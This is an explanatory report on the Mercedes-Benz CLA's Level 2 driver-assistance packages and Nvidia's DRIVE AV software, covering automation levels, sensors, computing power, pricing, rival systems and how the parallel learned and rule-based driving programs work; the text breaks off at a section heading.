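# The Mercedes-Benz CLA and Nvidia's driving software: what was promised, what was built and what reached drivers

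## What are the car, the two companies and the levels of driving automation?

The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the German carmaker's entry-level sedan. Its current generation runs driving software from Nvidia, the American designer of AI chips. At the CES trade show in Las Vegas on 5 January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the car would reach US roads in the first quarter, according to Bloomingbit's *First autonomous vehicle with Mercedes-Benz to launch in Q1* (2026). The function Huang was promoting, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO ("Assist Pro"), steers, brakes and turns through city traffic while the driver supervises. In early December 2026, American buyers are still waiting for it. Mercedes plans to give selected California owners early access this month, and Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* lists it as available in the United States and Germany from the first half of 2027.

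### The car

Mercedes presented the current CLA in March 2025 as the first of a new family of models, each available as an electric or a hybrid. The electric car came first, in two versions. The CLA 250+ has one rear motor and 268 horsepower, while the CLA 350 4MATIC adds a front motor, which gives it all-wheel drive and 349 horsepower. The battery holds 85 kilowatt-hours of usable energy, and Mercedes-Benz (2025) puts the range of the 250+ at up to 792 kilometres in the European test cycle. The hybrid combines a combustion engine with an electric motor inside the transmission, and can run on electricity alone at town speeds when it needs little power. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, expected the hybrid to go on sale in the US in late 2026 and to outsell the electric versions.

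The car is cheap by Mercedes standards. SlashGear's *Mercedes' New CLA Makes Tesla Autopilot Look Dated* gives a starting price of $48,500 for the electric CLA. The CLA 350 that Consumer Reports borrowed had a base price of $50,500, and the simpler assistance package, MB.DRIVE ASSIST ("basic Assist"), added $1,950.

New Mercedes technology normally appears first in the S-Class, the company's large flagship sedan, according to *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist*. The most likely reason the CLA came first this time is its operating system. Assist Pro needs MB.OS, which Mercedes developed itself and which controls the screens, driving assistance, comfort functions and drivetrain. The CLA was the first Mercedes to run entirely on MB.OS. Mercedes did not present the revised S-Class until 29 January 2026 (Mercedes-Benz, *The new S-Class*, 2026), ten months after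 the CLA and more than three weeks after Huang's speech.

The technology writer Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with Nvidia's head of automotive, Ali Kani, describes its hardware as deliberately modest, cheap enough for ordinary consumer cars and without lidar, the laser sensor that many robotaxis use to measure distance. The CLA has mostly lost its head start over other Mercedes models. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* lists the cars whose owners can take part in the California programme: the electric CLA, the electric GLC, the S-Class, the GLE and the GLS. The CLA hybrid is not included, though it should get the system with the general launch.

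### The two companies

Mercedes-Benz designs and sells the car, and calls itself the "architect" of its assistance systems. It fits these systems into the vehicle and works with a different software partner in each market. Nvidia sells carmakers the in-car computer, the driving software that runs on it, and the data-centre tools for training and testing that software. Mercedes describes Nvidia as its first strategic partner in automated driving, and says the two companies developed the city system for Western markets together.

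In China, Mercedes partners with Momenta, a local driving-software developer in which it has held a stake since 2017. Chinese customers have had Assist Pro since the new CLA was introduced there. The product name is the same, but experience with the Chinese version is poor evidence about the software Nvidia supplies.

### Who must do what at each level

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known by its number, J3016, starts from what it terms the dynamic driving task: steering, controlling speed, and watching the surroundings and responding to them. Choosing a destination is outside the task. Two more ideas complete the scheme. The "fallback" is whatever has to happen when the system fails or reaches its limits, and the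 "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as dry motorways below a certain speed. The six levels divide this work between person and machine:

- Level 0: the driver does everything. When the car in front slows down, the driver has to brake. Automatic emergency braking may cut in, but a momentary intervention does not count as driving automation.
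- Level 1: the system either steers or controls the speed. With adaptive cruise control holding the gap to the car ahead, the driver must still steer round the bend.
- Level 2: the system steers and controls the speed together. The driver must watch the road throughout, and brake at once if somebody steps out and the car does not slow.
- Level 3: the system performs the whole driving task under set conditions, for example in a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away, but must take the wheel promptly when the jam clears and the car signals a handover.
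- Level 4: the system needs no human to take over within its area or conditions. If it covers only motorways, a person who wants to travel further has to drive on from the exit. If nobody does, the car brings itself to a safe stop.
- Level 5: the system can drive wherever and whenever a human could. The person enters a destination.

In *Levels of Automation*, the US road safety regulator NHTSA describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

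Assist Pro is a Level 2 system, and Mercedes classes it as one. An earlier Mercedes system, Drive Pilot, was Level 3. Much of the coverage of Assist Pro, including WardsAuto and Bierenkoven's review, uses the label "Level 2++", which grew out of the older "Level 2+". SAE International's *Level 2+* (2021), a magazine article that is not part of the J3016 standard, describes how engineers began to explore the space between Levels 2 and 3 soon after the standard first appeared in 2014. Better sensors and processors let them offer more than existing Level 2 systems did, and they wanted to avoid the cost and uncertainty of Level 3, where the car has to hand control back to a person who may not be paying attention.

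J3016 has no level between Level 2 and Level 3. It describes its levels as "discrete and mutually exclusive", and these two differ in who must watch the road and respond. A system that also copes with city streets has a larger operational design domain, but the size of that domain does not determine which of the two levels applies. The driver of a CLA crossing San Francisco with Assist Pro has the same duty to watch the road and respond as the driver of a car that only keeps its lane on the motorway.

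The label does help distinguish Level 2 systems that handle city streets from those that don't, which a buyer would want to know and the SAE number alone does not show. Rivers (2026), in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S*, notes that General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are also Level 2 and do not handle everyday city traffic. But the standard does not define the plus signs, and they suggest a car partway to Level 3 even though the driver has the same responsibility as in any other Level 2 car. "Level 2, including city streets" would convey the same information without that suggestion.

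J3016 assigns a level according to the roles the manufacturer designed for the system and the driver, regardless of how well the system drives or what the driver does on a given trip. If Assist Pro drove for a month without a mistake, it would still be Level 2, and a person who spent that month looking at a phone would still be the driver. Huang used looser language in January 2026, when he spoke of "the first AV car from Nvidia", according to NDTV's *NVIDIA Unveils 'Alpamayo', World's 1st Reasoning AI For Autonomous Cars* (2026). AV stands for autonomous vehicle. J3016 uses the term "automated driving system" only from Level 3 upwards, and lists both "autonomous" and "self-driving" as terms to avoid.

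### What a "stack" is

A driving stack is the chain of hardware and software that turns sensor readings into movements of the steering, motor and brakes. Baldwin (2026), in *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system*, gives an example from a ride through San Francisco in an electric CLA, with Assist Pro switched on and Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes's driver-assistance team in the driver's seat. When a pedestrian in the middle of a block looked about to walk into the street, the car immediately moved over a little.

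A traditional stack, in which engineers build each step as a separate program, handles such an event in five stages. The distances here are illustrative.

1. Sensing. Cameras photograph the street many times a second, and radar measures how far away objects are and how fast they are moving. The CLA has ten cameras, five radar sensors and 12 ultrasonic sensors.
2. Perception. Software picks out a shape in the images, classifies it as a person, and places it 20 metres ahead at the edge of the road. It then follows the same person from one image to the next.
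3. Prediction. The system estimates where the person could be over the next few seconds. Staying on the kerb may be the likeliest outcome, with a real chance of a step into the lane.
4. Planning. The system compares the paths open to the car, such as holding its line, slowing down or shifting to the left, and weighs the risk to the pedestrian against the oncoming traffic. It settles on a small shift to the left.
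5. Control. The system converts that path into a steering angle and a motor or brake force, checks how the car has actually moved, and corrects the difference.

The loop then starts again with new images. At 25 miles per hour a car covers about 11 metres every second, so with a half-second delay anywhere in the chain, it travels more than five metres further before it responds.

Engineers like this design because they can inspect, test and replace each part. Its weakness, as Se explains, is that each stage passes on a simplified picture. If perception reports only "pedestrian, standing", the planner never receives the turn of the head or shift of weight that would have warned a human driver. Nvidia's driving software, DRIVE AV, therefore does most of the driving with an end-to-end model, a neural network trained to go from sensor data to a path without hand-written steps in between. A separate,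 rule-based classical safety stack runs beside the model and limits its choices.

Huang used "stack" in a wider sense, to mean layers of technology piled on one another. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes his description of the CLA as Nvidia's "first entire stack endeavor". The chip is the bottom layer. Se places DriveOS, the system software that handles sensor data and runs the chip, above it, and DRIVE AV above that. The last part is Nvidia's data-centre systems for training and simulation. A company can sell a carmaker the chip alone and leave the rest to others. A "full-stack" supplier provides every layer of the driving system, although the carmaker still has to make it work with the brakes, the steering and the rest of the vehicle.

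### Chips, TOPS and updates

Current cars with Nvidia's system use DRIVE AGX Orin, a computer based on a system-on-chip. A system-on-chip puts general-purpose processor cores, graphics cores and circuits specialised for neural networks on a single piece of silicon, while a desktop computer usually spreads them over several chips. Combining them saves space and power and shortens the distance data has to travel.

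Mercedes rates the CLA's driving computer at up to 254 TOPS, or 254 trillion operations per second. An operation is a simple calculation, such as a multiplication or an addition, and a neural network consists largely of these. If each of the ten cameras delivered 30 images a second, the computer could perform at most roughly 850 billion operations per image. In practice it would perform fewer, because chipmakers usually count TOPS with low-precision numbers and every circuit busy, and real programs spend part of their time waiting for data. The figure helps show how large a model the car can run fast enough for driving, but not how well the model drives.

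An over-the-air update is new software that the car receives through its mobile data connection, without a visit to a workshop. The CLA is the first Mercedes to receive updates to its driving assistance this way. MB.OS makes this possible by separating software from hardware, so programmers can change one without redesigning the other. The owner needs a Mercedes account, an active data service and mobile coverage. Hogan, in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, reports that owners of suitable cars will be able to buy Assist Pro from the digital store in the vehicle, so a CLA sold before the launch can gain the function later.

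However, updates cannot add a missing camera or computer. Hogan notes that some electric GLCs will never get Assist Pro because their owners did not order the necessary hardware. Mercedes-Benz warns on its US site that it may discontinue features as well as add them. Two journalists who test the same CLA model ten months apart may be testing quite different software.

### The product names

Mercedes groups its assistance functions under the name MB.DRIVE, and Nvidia uses the name DRIVE for much of its car business, so the two names are easy to confuse.

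| Name | Owner | Function |
|---|---|---|
| MB.OS | Mercedes-Benz | Operating system for the whole car |
| MB.DRIVE ASSIST (basic Assist) | Mercedes-Benz | Level 2: keeps the car centred in its lane and changes lanes when the driver taps the indicator |
| MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO (Assist Pro) | Mercedes-Benz | Level 2: assists along a whole navigation route, including city streets |
| Hands-Free Highway Assist | Mercedes-Benz | Level 2: lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways |
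| DRIVE AGX Orin and Thor | Nvidia | In-car computers; Thor is newer and more powerful |
| DRIVE AV | Nvidia | Driving software, from interpreting sensor data to choosing a path |
| Halos | Nvidia | Safety framework covering chips, software and testing |
| Hyperion | Nvidia | Reference design for a car's computers and sensors, on which carmakers can build |
| Alpamayo | Nvidia | Family of open driving models that write out reasons for their manoeuvres |

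Two of these names have a second use. Kani, in conversation with Se, and Hogan also use "Halos" for the rule-based checks inside the car. Hogan calls the AI that drives the CLA the "Alpamayo stack", whereas Se describes the open Alpamayo models as research tools from which Nvidia derives smaller models for cars.

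## What can the car do, and what must the driver still do?

As of 6 December 2026, an American buyer could get a CLA that kept its distance from the car ahead, held its lane and changed lanes when the driver tapped the indicator. City driving and hands-free highway driving, the two functions Mercedes was promoting, were not yet on general sale. Mercedes sells these functions in separate packages, but news coverage often doesn't distinguish between them.

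### The packages

Every CLA comes with Distance Assist DISTRONIC, Mercedes's adaptive cruise control, according to Edmunds' *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever*. The driver sets a speed and a following distance, and the car keeps to both. *Driver Assistance Features*, on Mercedes-Benz's US site, adds that DISTRONIC can brake to a standstill and set off again. The driver does all the steering. Other standard functions intervene only briefly, for example to brake before a rear-end collision or to correct a drift out of the lane.

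Basic Assist adds lane centring and lane changes at a tap of the indicator, which makes the combination a Level 2 system. Mercedes-Benz's factsheet *MB.DRIVE* (2026) describes the steering only as helping the car through slight curves.

In November 2026 Mercedes announced three further functions, which Salisbury (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz unveils hands-free driving*, lists separately. The first lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In the US it is called Hands-Free Highway Assist, and it works only on approved roads, at up to 85 mph (137 km/h), with adaptive cruise control running, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. It is still Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road. Mercedes's older Drive Pilot let the driver look away, but its top speed was only 95 km/h, according to CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll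 out urban assisted driving in Germany*.

The second new function, Proactive Lane Change Assist, starts and completes lane changes without the driver tapping the lever. The car may change lanes to overtake slower traffic or to reach an exit on the route. This is not entirely new for Mercedes, which describes a similar function for other models on its US site. That function moves the car left to overtake.

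The third, Assist Pro, is a step up from the highway function because it signals, turns and stops at stop signs all the way to the destination, according to Langness (2026) in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*.

A separate system, MB.DRIVE PARKING ASSIST, looks for parking spaces on both sides of the car, including some without white lines, and steers the car into them. It can also drive the car out of a space that the driver entered by hand. An optional extra reverses the car along part of the route it has just taken, which helps in a dead end. A more expensive version, PARKING ASSIST 360, adds an all-round camera view.

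| Package | What the car does | Where | Hands and eyes | Could US buyers have it on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard functions with DISTRONIC | Holds speed and distance; brakes in some emergencies | Most roads | Driver steers and watches the road | Yes, standard |
| Basic Assist | Also steers within the lane; changes lanes at a tap of the indicator | Mainly highways | Hands on, eyes on the road | Yes, for $1,950 |
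| Hands-Free Highway Assist | Steers, brakes and accelerates at up to 85 mph | Approved highways | Hands off allowed, eyes on the road | No general sale; early access for selected Californians due in December |
| Proactive Lane Change Assist | Starts and completes lane changes itself | Highways | Eyes on the road; hands off only with Hands-Free Highway Assist | No general sale |
| Assist Pro | Drives the whole navigation route under supervision | City streets and highways | Hands on, eyes on the road | No general sale; early access for selected Californians due in December |
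| Parking Assist | Finds a space and steers in or out | Car parks and kerbsides | Driver watches the surroundings throughout | Yes, in equipment packages |

Mercedes describes Assist Pro more narrowly in the US than it does internationally. Edmunds found that the upgrade from basic Assist appears on the US options list as a single item, "Stop Sign and Traffic Light Function". According to the US site, the car brakes for signs and lights while DISTRONIC is on, but the driver must tap a button to set off again. The company's international page, however, lists moving off at traffic lights as one of Assist Pro's functions. Tim Stevens, who rode in a pre-release CLA for the consumer research company J.D. Power, watched it accelerate through a junction by itself once the light was green and the way was clear. The US text probably describes a reduced version, which early-access drivers will be able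 to check.

### One trip with Assist Pro

No single test drive covered everything a commuter might meet, so the trip below combines incidents from several, most of them in San Francisco.

To turn the system on, the driver enters a destination, starts route guidance and presses a button on the steering wheel. An icon behind the wheel shows that the system is on. The car needs the destination to choose lanes and turns. The driver keeps their hands on the wheel as the car pulls away.

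The car stops at red traffic lights. On the Edmunds ride, it waited briefly after one light turned green, crossed rail tracks and turned left into the correct lane. Later, at red lights with signs forbidding a right turn on red, it waited for green and for pedestrians to leave the crossing. The driver didn't have to press anything, but a supervising driver must still check, as the car does, that the light is green, that nobody is still crossing and that no vehicle from the side is about to run the red. If the car moves when it shouldn't, the driver must brake.

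A four-way stop is harder, because no signal shows who goes first. In the US the first car to arrive normally has priority, and drivers often sort out ties by hesitating or waving. On the Edmunds ride, the CLA and another vehicle stopped at the same moment. The CLA waited a few moments, until the other driver was clearly giving way, and then went. Bierenkoven had to take over and steer through a four-way stop that was partly blocked by roadworks. At these junctions, a driver needs to have been watching the road to know which cars arrived first.

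When a double-parked truck blocks the lane, the car has to cross into the oncoming lane to pass it. On the Edmunds ride, the car did this around a parked car while another vehicle was approaching, with enough time to spare. The driver has a few seconds to decide whether the gap in oncoming traffic is big enough, and brakes if it isn't. If the gap is big enough but the car is passing too close to the truck, the driver only needs to steer away.

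On the highway, Assist Pro helps with joining, changing lanes and taking the exit. If the car also has Hands-Free Highway Assist, the driver can let go of the wheel on approved roads but must keep watching, and roadworks show why. Dickmann (2026), an engineering consultant who used to work at Mercedes, rode in a prototype from the streets of Sindelfingen, near Stuttgart, onto the A81 motorway, where temporary lane markings conflicted with the old ones. The car followed the temporary lane without wavering, but a supervising driver would still have needed to know which lines were valid to notice a mistake. When the car returns to city streets, the driver must hold the wheel again.

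In January Mercedes promised help "from the parking lot to the destination", in a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Mercedes Launches Parking Lot to Destination Driver Assist in USA* (2026). But George reported the same month in *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving. It Handles City Streets* that the system would find its own parking space "eventually". Until then, the driver picks a space and either parks by hand or uses the parking assistant and watches the surroundings while the car manoeuvres.

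### Cooperative steering

In many Level 2 cars, the driver and the system take turns steering. If the driver steers against the system, it either switches off or resists. A Mercedes-Benz manual gives an example of switching off, in which an automatic lane change ends if the driver steers too forcefully, steers the other way or lets go of the wheel. An arrow on the display then turns red, a message appears and sometimes a warning sounds. Stevens describes the kind that resists, where the driver needs a firm grip to override the car.

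Neither behaviour suits city driving. A driver may want to give a cyclist half a metre more room. If the system switches off, the driver has to notice, steer past the cyclist unaided and switch it back on. If the system resists, the driver has to keep pressure on the wheel, because the car drifts back to the system's chosen line as soon as the pressure eases. City drivers make small corrections like this every few minutes, so many would soon stop using the system.

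Assist Pro stays on when the driver corrects its steering. Mercedes-Benz states that drivers can adjust the steering while the system is active, which is called "cooperative steering". On a two-way street with parked cars on both sides, Bierenkoven found the car running too close to the oncoming lane and nudged the wheel. The car moved over and kept to the new line. When the Mercedes engineer driving Stevens wanted more room around badly parked vehicles, he turned the wheel, then relaxed his grip, and the car carried on without him pressing a button.

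Pressing the accelerator also does not necessarily switch the system off, Dickmann reports, so a driver can hurry the car along at a junction. Lucas Bolster, who manages automated and assisted driving at Mercedes, told George that this was meant for more aggressive drivers who find the car too cautious. Drivers can also ask for a lane change or take a different turning from the one on the map, according to Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes in Gizmodo's *Mercedes-Benz Chases After Tesla's FSD With MB.Drive Assist Pro*.

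The evidence for the basic behaviour is good. Bierenkoven felt it through the wheel, and Stevens saw a company driver use it. Mercedes also says its cars will be able to learn a driver's preferences from these corrections, but a nudge that holds for the length of one street does not establish that. The company is also working on more and less assertive driving modes, which would be a simpler way to suit different tastes.

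Because the car and the driver both contribute, cooperative steering may also leave drivers less sure how much the car is doing at a given moment. An on-off system alerts drivers with a chime or a red symbol when they are steering alone. The legal position is the same with both, but a driver who believes the car is handling a bend may react late if it isn't.

### Hands, eyes and ignored warnings

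The CLA's steering wheel has a capacitive rim, which senses the small electrical change caused by a hand, so a light touch is enough. Many other cars measure turning force instead, and a driver who holds the wheel steady has to jiggle it now and then to be detected. Stevens reports that Assist Pro deactivates if the driver lets go.

A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, so the car also checks where the driver is looking, as Dickmann describes. The test driver in Sindelfingen had to hold the wheel in a prescribed way because the car was a prototype. Dickmann expects owners of the production version to be able to hold it naturally and comfortably.

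However, EVMagz, writing about the planned German launch, reports Mercedes as saying that drivers may briefly take their hands off the wheel. Most other coverage describes a hands-on system, including DeMattia in November and, a day later, 송 (2026) in *벤츠 MB.드라이브 어시스트 프로, 이중주차는 능숙했지만 보행자 앞에선 브레이크를 밟았다*, on a Korean news site. Both versions may be true if the car allows a short interval before it reacts, but American drivers should plan to keep their hands on the wheel.

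Mercedes requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in the city but not on the highway. Bolster told George that Mercedes saw no good safety case for hands-free city driving, because letting go of the wheel lengthens the driver's reaction time. Letting go also slows reactions on the highway, where a car at 85 mph covers about 38 metres a second. But a controlled-access highway has no crossings, traffic lights or oncoming cars in the next lane, and drivers can usually see trouble from further away. In a city, a child can appear between two parked cars a few metres away. The difference in rules makes sense as long as highway drivers are watching the road.

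George asked Bolster why anyone would use the system instead of simply driving if their hands and eyes are both busy anyway. Bolster answered that finding the right lane for the next turn is stressful in an unfamiliar city, and that supervising is a little more relaxing than doing everything. George was not convinced, because he had found supervising Tesla's system in a city more tiring than driving. Both can be right, because a visitor has more navigation work to hand over than a commuter who knows every junction. Bolster's argument is therefore strongest for trips to unfamiliar places, which most owners make only occasionally.

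If the driver stops responding altogether, Mercedes cars can bring themselves to a halt. The US site describes a function called Active Emergency Stop Assist, part of the Driver Assistance Package on many of the company's models:

1. The system registers that the driver is inactive, for instance because there has been no steering for a long time.
2. It prompts the driver to take control.
3. If nothing happens, the car slows gently in its lane and alerts the traffic around it.
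4. After it has stopped, it can call for help and unlock the doors.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation, found that an earlier electric Mercedes, the EQE, moves to the slowest lane before it stops. This is safer, because a car stopped in a fast lane is a serious hazard. Both descriptions concern other Mercedes models or the range in general, so they are only a guide to what a CLA with Assist Pro would do. The emergency stop responds to a driver who is ill or asleep, but does little about the more common problem of a driver who glances at the road just often enough to avoid setting off the warnings.

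### What it costs

Basic Assist costs $1,950 in the US. Cars.com's *2026 Mercedes-Benz CLA 250+ CLA 250+ specs & colors* listed that price early in the year, and CBT News gave the same figure in its later report on the German launch plans. CBT News describes the package as a limited version of Assist Pro that includes parking assistance. On the Cars.com listing, however, the package includes only Steering Assist and Lane Change Assist, and Parking Assist comes in separate equipment packages that start at $1,100.

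In January 2026, Mercedes announced a price of $3,950 for three years of Assist Pro, or about $110 a month. A news report from that month, reposted by LexisNexis, says customers would also be able to subscribe by the month or the year, at prices to be announced later. The $3,950 includes the functions of basic Assist, so Assist Pro costs $2,000 more than basic Assist alone, or roughly $56 a month over the three years.

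The $3,950 price from January is still the latest, but it is eleven months old and Mercedes has yet to sell the system to the American public at that price. In November 송 still described subscriptions lasting from one month to three years, but gave no new price. DeMattia's report gives no announced price for Hands-Free Highway Assist.

Many people keep a car for longer than three years. According to the Mercedes factsheet, owners can extend expired digital functions for a fee if the company still offers them for that vehicle. A buyer who pays $3,950 at the start therefore doesn't know whether the subscription will be available in the fourth year or what it will cost. The hardware stays in the car either way, and owners can drop the subscription and resume it later.

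### Tesla, GM and Ford

All the systems in the table below are Level 2. They differ in where they work and in whether the driver may let go of the wheel.

| System | Function | Permitted roads | Hands | US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Assist Pro | Supervised driving along a whole route | City streets and highways | On the wheel | $3,950 for three years (announced January 2026; not yet on general sale) |
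| Mercedes Hands-Free Highway Assist | Steering and speed control, with automatic lane changes | Approved highways, up to 85 mph | Off allowed | Not announced |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Supervised driving along a whole route | City streets and highways | Off allowed | About $8,000 once, or $99 a month (January 2026; may have changed) |
| GM Super Cruise | Hands-free highway driving | Highways; not everyday city traffic | Off allowed | Current price unconfirmed |
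| Ford BlueCruise | Hands-free highway driving | Highways; not everyday city traffic | Off allowed | Current price unconfirmed |

In January 2026 the CLA and its American rivals had almost opposite strengths. Stevens pointed out that GM and Ford already offered hands-free driving, while Assist Pro required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. As described in the November announcement, the highway function closes that gap, and DeMattia likens it to Super Cruise. Owners who mainly want help on long highway journeys will have little reason to pay for the city function. George thought most of the demand was for hands-free highway systems.

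Tesla is the nearest competitor to Assist Pro. In November, Rivers described Tesla as the only mainstream carmaker that lets owners drive hands-free from one point to another. Mercedes will also offer point-to-point driving, but not hands-free in town, and it will charge slightly more if the January prices still hold. Three years of Tesla's subscription would have cost $3,564, which is $386 less than Assist Pro. Tesla's one-off purchase would have been cheaper only for somebody who kept the car for more than six years.

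## How do the sensors, computer and software drive the car?

Mercedes uses radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, while Tesla's system relies on cameras and AI alone, as George notes. Nvidia also adds a second driving program that checks the first. Both programs run on a car computer whose published speed fell by half between January and November 2026.

### The 27 sensors

Mercedes-Benz now says the car has 27 sensors. In January it wrote of "some 30 sensors", but the statement CleanTechnica quoted listed the same numbers of cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors, so 30 was probably 27 rounded up.

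| Sensor | What it measures | Where it fails | What can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras (10) | Colour and shape: traffic lights, signs, lane markings, people | Low sun, darkness, fog, dirt; distance is only an estimate | Radar, for distance and speed |
| Radar (5) | Distance and approach speed, from radio echoes | Coarse outlines, no colour or text, weak echoes from soft or small objects | Cameras, which show what the object is |
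| Ultrasonic (12) | Distance to objects within a few metres, from sound echoes | Anything further away; thin or sound-absorbing objects | Surround cameras |

heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* lists a wide-angle and a telephoto camera at the front of the car, four surround cameras that cover 360 degrees, and four side cameras for cross-traffic and blind spots. A camera records an object's direction but not its distance. A child nearby and an adult further off can fill the same number of pixels, so the software has to estimate distance from clues such as the point where the feet meet the road.

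Radar measures distance directly, from the time an echo takes to return. If the object is moving towards or away from the car, the echo returns at a slightly different frequency, which gives the approach speed. Ultrasonic sensors also time echoes, but they use sound, which travels much more slowly. An echo from a wall one metre away takes about six thousandths of a second, which is fast enough for parking, but the sound fades too quickly to detect an oncoming car 50 metres away.

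Quartz describes a ride through San Francisco in which the car came up behind a stopped delivery van while a bus approached in the other direction and pedestrians crossed between them. The car detected the van's hazard lights, checked that the van had stopped, estimated the bus's speed and distance, waited for the pedestrians and then moved left. This situation calls for both cameras and radar, because only a camera can detect hazard lights and radar is better at measuring the speed of a bus.

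Some information comes only from the cameras. Radar and ultrasound can't measure the colour of a traffic light, for example. If low sun washes out the light in one camera's image, another camera may have a better view, but if none does, the driver has to read the light.

### No lidar and no detailed city map

Lidar uses laser pulses to produce a detailed three-dimensional outline of the surroundings, even at night. It would help most with an object such as a fallen branch on an unlit road, which returns a weak radar echo and barely shows up in a camera image.

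The CLA does without lidar partly because of its cost and partly because the driver is there to notice what the sensors miss. Dickmann, who has worked on radar and sensor design for more than 20 years, says a Level 2 system doesn't need lidar if it has suitable cameras and radar. Nvidia's Ali Kani told Quartz that a Level 4 car would need lidar as well as a more powerful computer. Both can be right, since nobody has to watch the road in a Level 4 car. The case for leaving lidar out of the CLA therefore depends on how attentive the driver is.

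Dickmann also compared the CLA with a demonstration car from Wayve, a British driving-software company, which had fewer sensors. He thought the CLA's extra sensors probably helped it drive steadily through confusing roadworks. That is plausible, but a one-hour ride in sunshine isn't enough to separate the effect of the sensors from that of the software.

Many robotaxi developers have relied on high-definition maps, which record every lane, kerb, sign and traffic light in advance, often to within centimetres. Kani told Quartz that Nvidia does not want to map one city after another, because its carmaker customers sell worldwide.

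The car takes its route from an ordinary navigation map and works out the lanes, stop lines and signs from its sensors as it drives, according to VideoToBlog's *Navigating San Francisco*. This is a machine-written summary of an Nvidia video of a demonstration drive by Sarah Tariq, the company's vice-president of autonomous driving software. The summary turns "Orin" into "RN", so its wording is not a reliable record of what Tariq said.

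This approach suits roadworks, where a stored map may be out of date. But it also leaves the car without a detailed record of the road. If a parked truck hides a stop sign, a high-definition map would still show the sign, while the CLA has to infer it from the junction or from how other drivers behave.

### Why the computer's rating fell from 508 to 254 TOPS

In a January 2026 statement quoted by CleanTechnica, Mercedes gave the computer's performance as up to 508 TOPS. By November, Mercedes's website listed it as up to 254 TOPS. Neither company appears to have published a reason for the difference.

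The lower figure matches a single Orin chip. A developer presentation by Nvidia rates the Orin-X at 254 TOPS for calculations with eight-bit integers. Two such chips would provide 508 TOPS, and an undated Nvidia brochure describes a Level 2+ design with two, one for driving and parking and the other for AI functions in the cockpit. Mercedes may have used the total for that design in January and later counted only the driving chip, but this is a guess.

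Mercedes is less likely to have halved the driving computer's processing power during the year. Kani told Quartz that the demonstration car used a single Orin, and heise online reported 254 TOPS after its own drive in San Francisco. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a weaker source, gave the same figure in January. The journalists' early test drives therefore probably used the same computing power that buyers will get.

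Both TOPS and memory speed limit the software. According to Nvidia's presentation, Orin-X can move up to 200 gigabytes per second to and from memory. A neural network with a billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one gigabyte, so reading it once from memory takes at least five thousandths of a second, however fast the chip calculates.

Orin also has pairs of processor cores that run in "lock-step". Both cores perform the same calculation, and a mismatch shows a hardware error. This catches an electrical fault that changes a number, but not a mistake in the program, because both cores will then produce the same wrong answer.

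### Two driving programs in parallel

According to Nvidia's safety report, an end-to-end model produces a trajectory, which is a planned path with times attached, such as the car's intended position at every tenth of a second for the next few seconds. At CES, Huang said Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of reasoning models, was trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", as quoted by Axios. Taken literally, that would mean the model controls the steering and brakes directly. The difference matters because another program can check a trajectory for collisions before the car follows it, while a single steering command gives much less information about where the car will be in three seconds.

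The summary of Tariq's drive gives the fullest account of how the two parts of DRIVE AV work together:

1. Both programs receive the sensor data and the navigation route.
2. The end-to-end model converts them straight into a trajectory, based on patterns it has learned from large amounts of human driving.
3. The classical program works through the separate stages of a traditional stack, from perception to planning, and arrives at a trajectory of its own.
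4. A selection module picks the trajectory that best meets the requirements for safety and comfort.
5. The car starts to follow that trajectory, and the process begins again with new sensor data.

The learned part of the software produces behaviour that engineers would struggle to write as rules. Baldwin reports that the CLA had learned to drive mostly in the left of two lanes, where it met fewer parked cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A rule for this would need exceptions for right turns, left-turn queues and many other situations. A model trained on human driving can learn the behaviour and most of its exceptions.

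Other accounts give the classical program a different role. According to heise online, the end-to-end model proposes how to drive and the classical one only checks its proposals. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) reports that Huang described the classical program as a fallback, which a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to when confidence is low. But *NVIDIA's L2 to L4 strategy*, by the software company Spyrosoft, says the car normally follows the neural network's trajectory while the classical program limits it at all times, not only when the AI fails.

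These descriptions are compatible if the classical program checks every proposed path and also keeps its own trajectory ready. Nvidia's product page supports this reading, because it calls the classical part a "perception and planning stack". If the program could only reject paths, the car would need something else to follow after each rejection, probably an emergency stop.

Quartz reports that for each new input, the system runs ten quick predictions of what could happen next, and the car acts when eight of them agree on the same safe move. Quartz doesn't explain whether this happens inside the end-to-end model or in the selection step. Either way, eight matching predictions are weaker evidence than eight independent predictions would be, because if all ten start from data in which the software has missed a cyclist, all ten can agree on a path that hits the cyclist.

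The classical program is also only partly rule-based. Mercedes's Bolster told George that the car runs "two AI models in parallel". According to Nvidia's safety report, the older, modular generation of driving software already used several neural networks for perception. The rules mostly govern what the car may do once those networks have identified what is around it. Engineers can still look up which object the program detected and which rule it applied. TechRadar's *I took a ride in an Nvidia-powered autonomous Mercedes at GTC 2026* (2026) describes the classical program as "fully traceable".

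### An unprotected left turn

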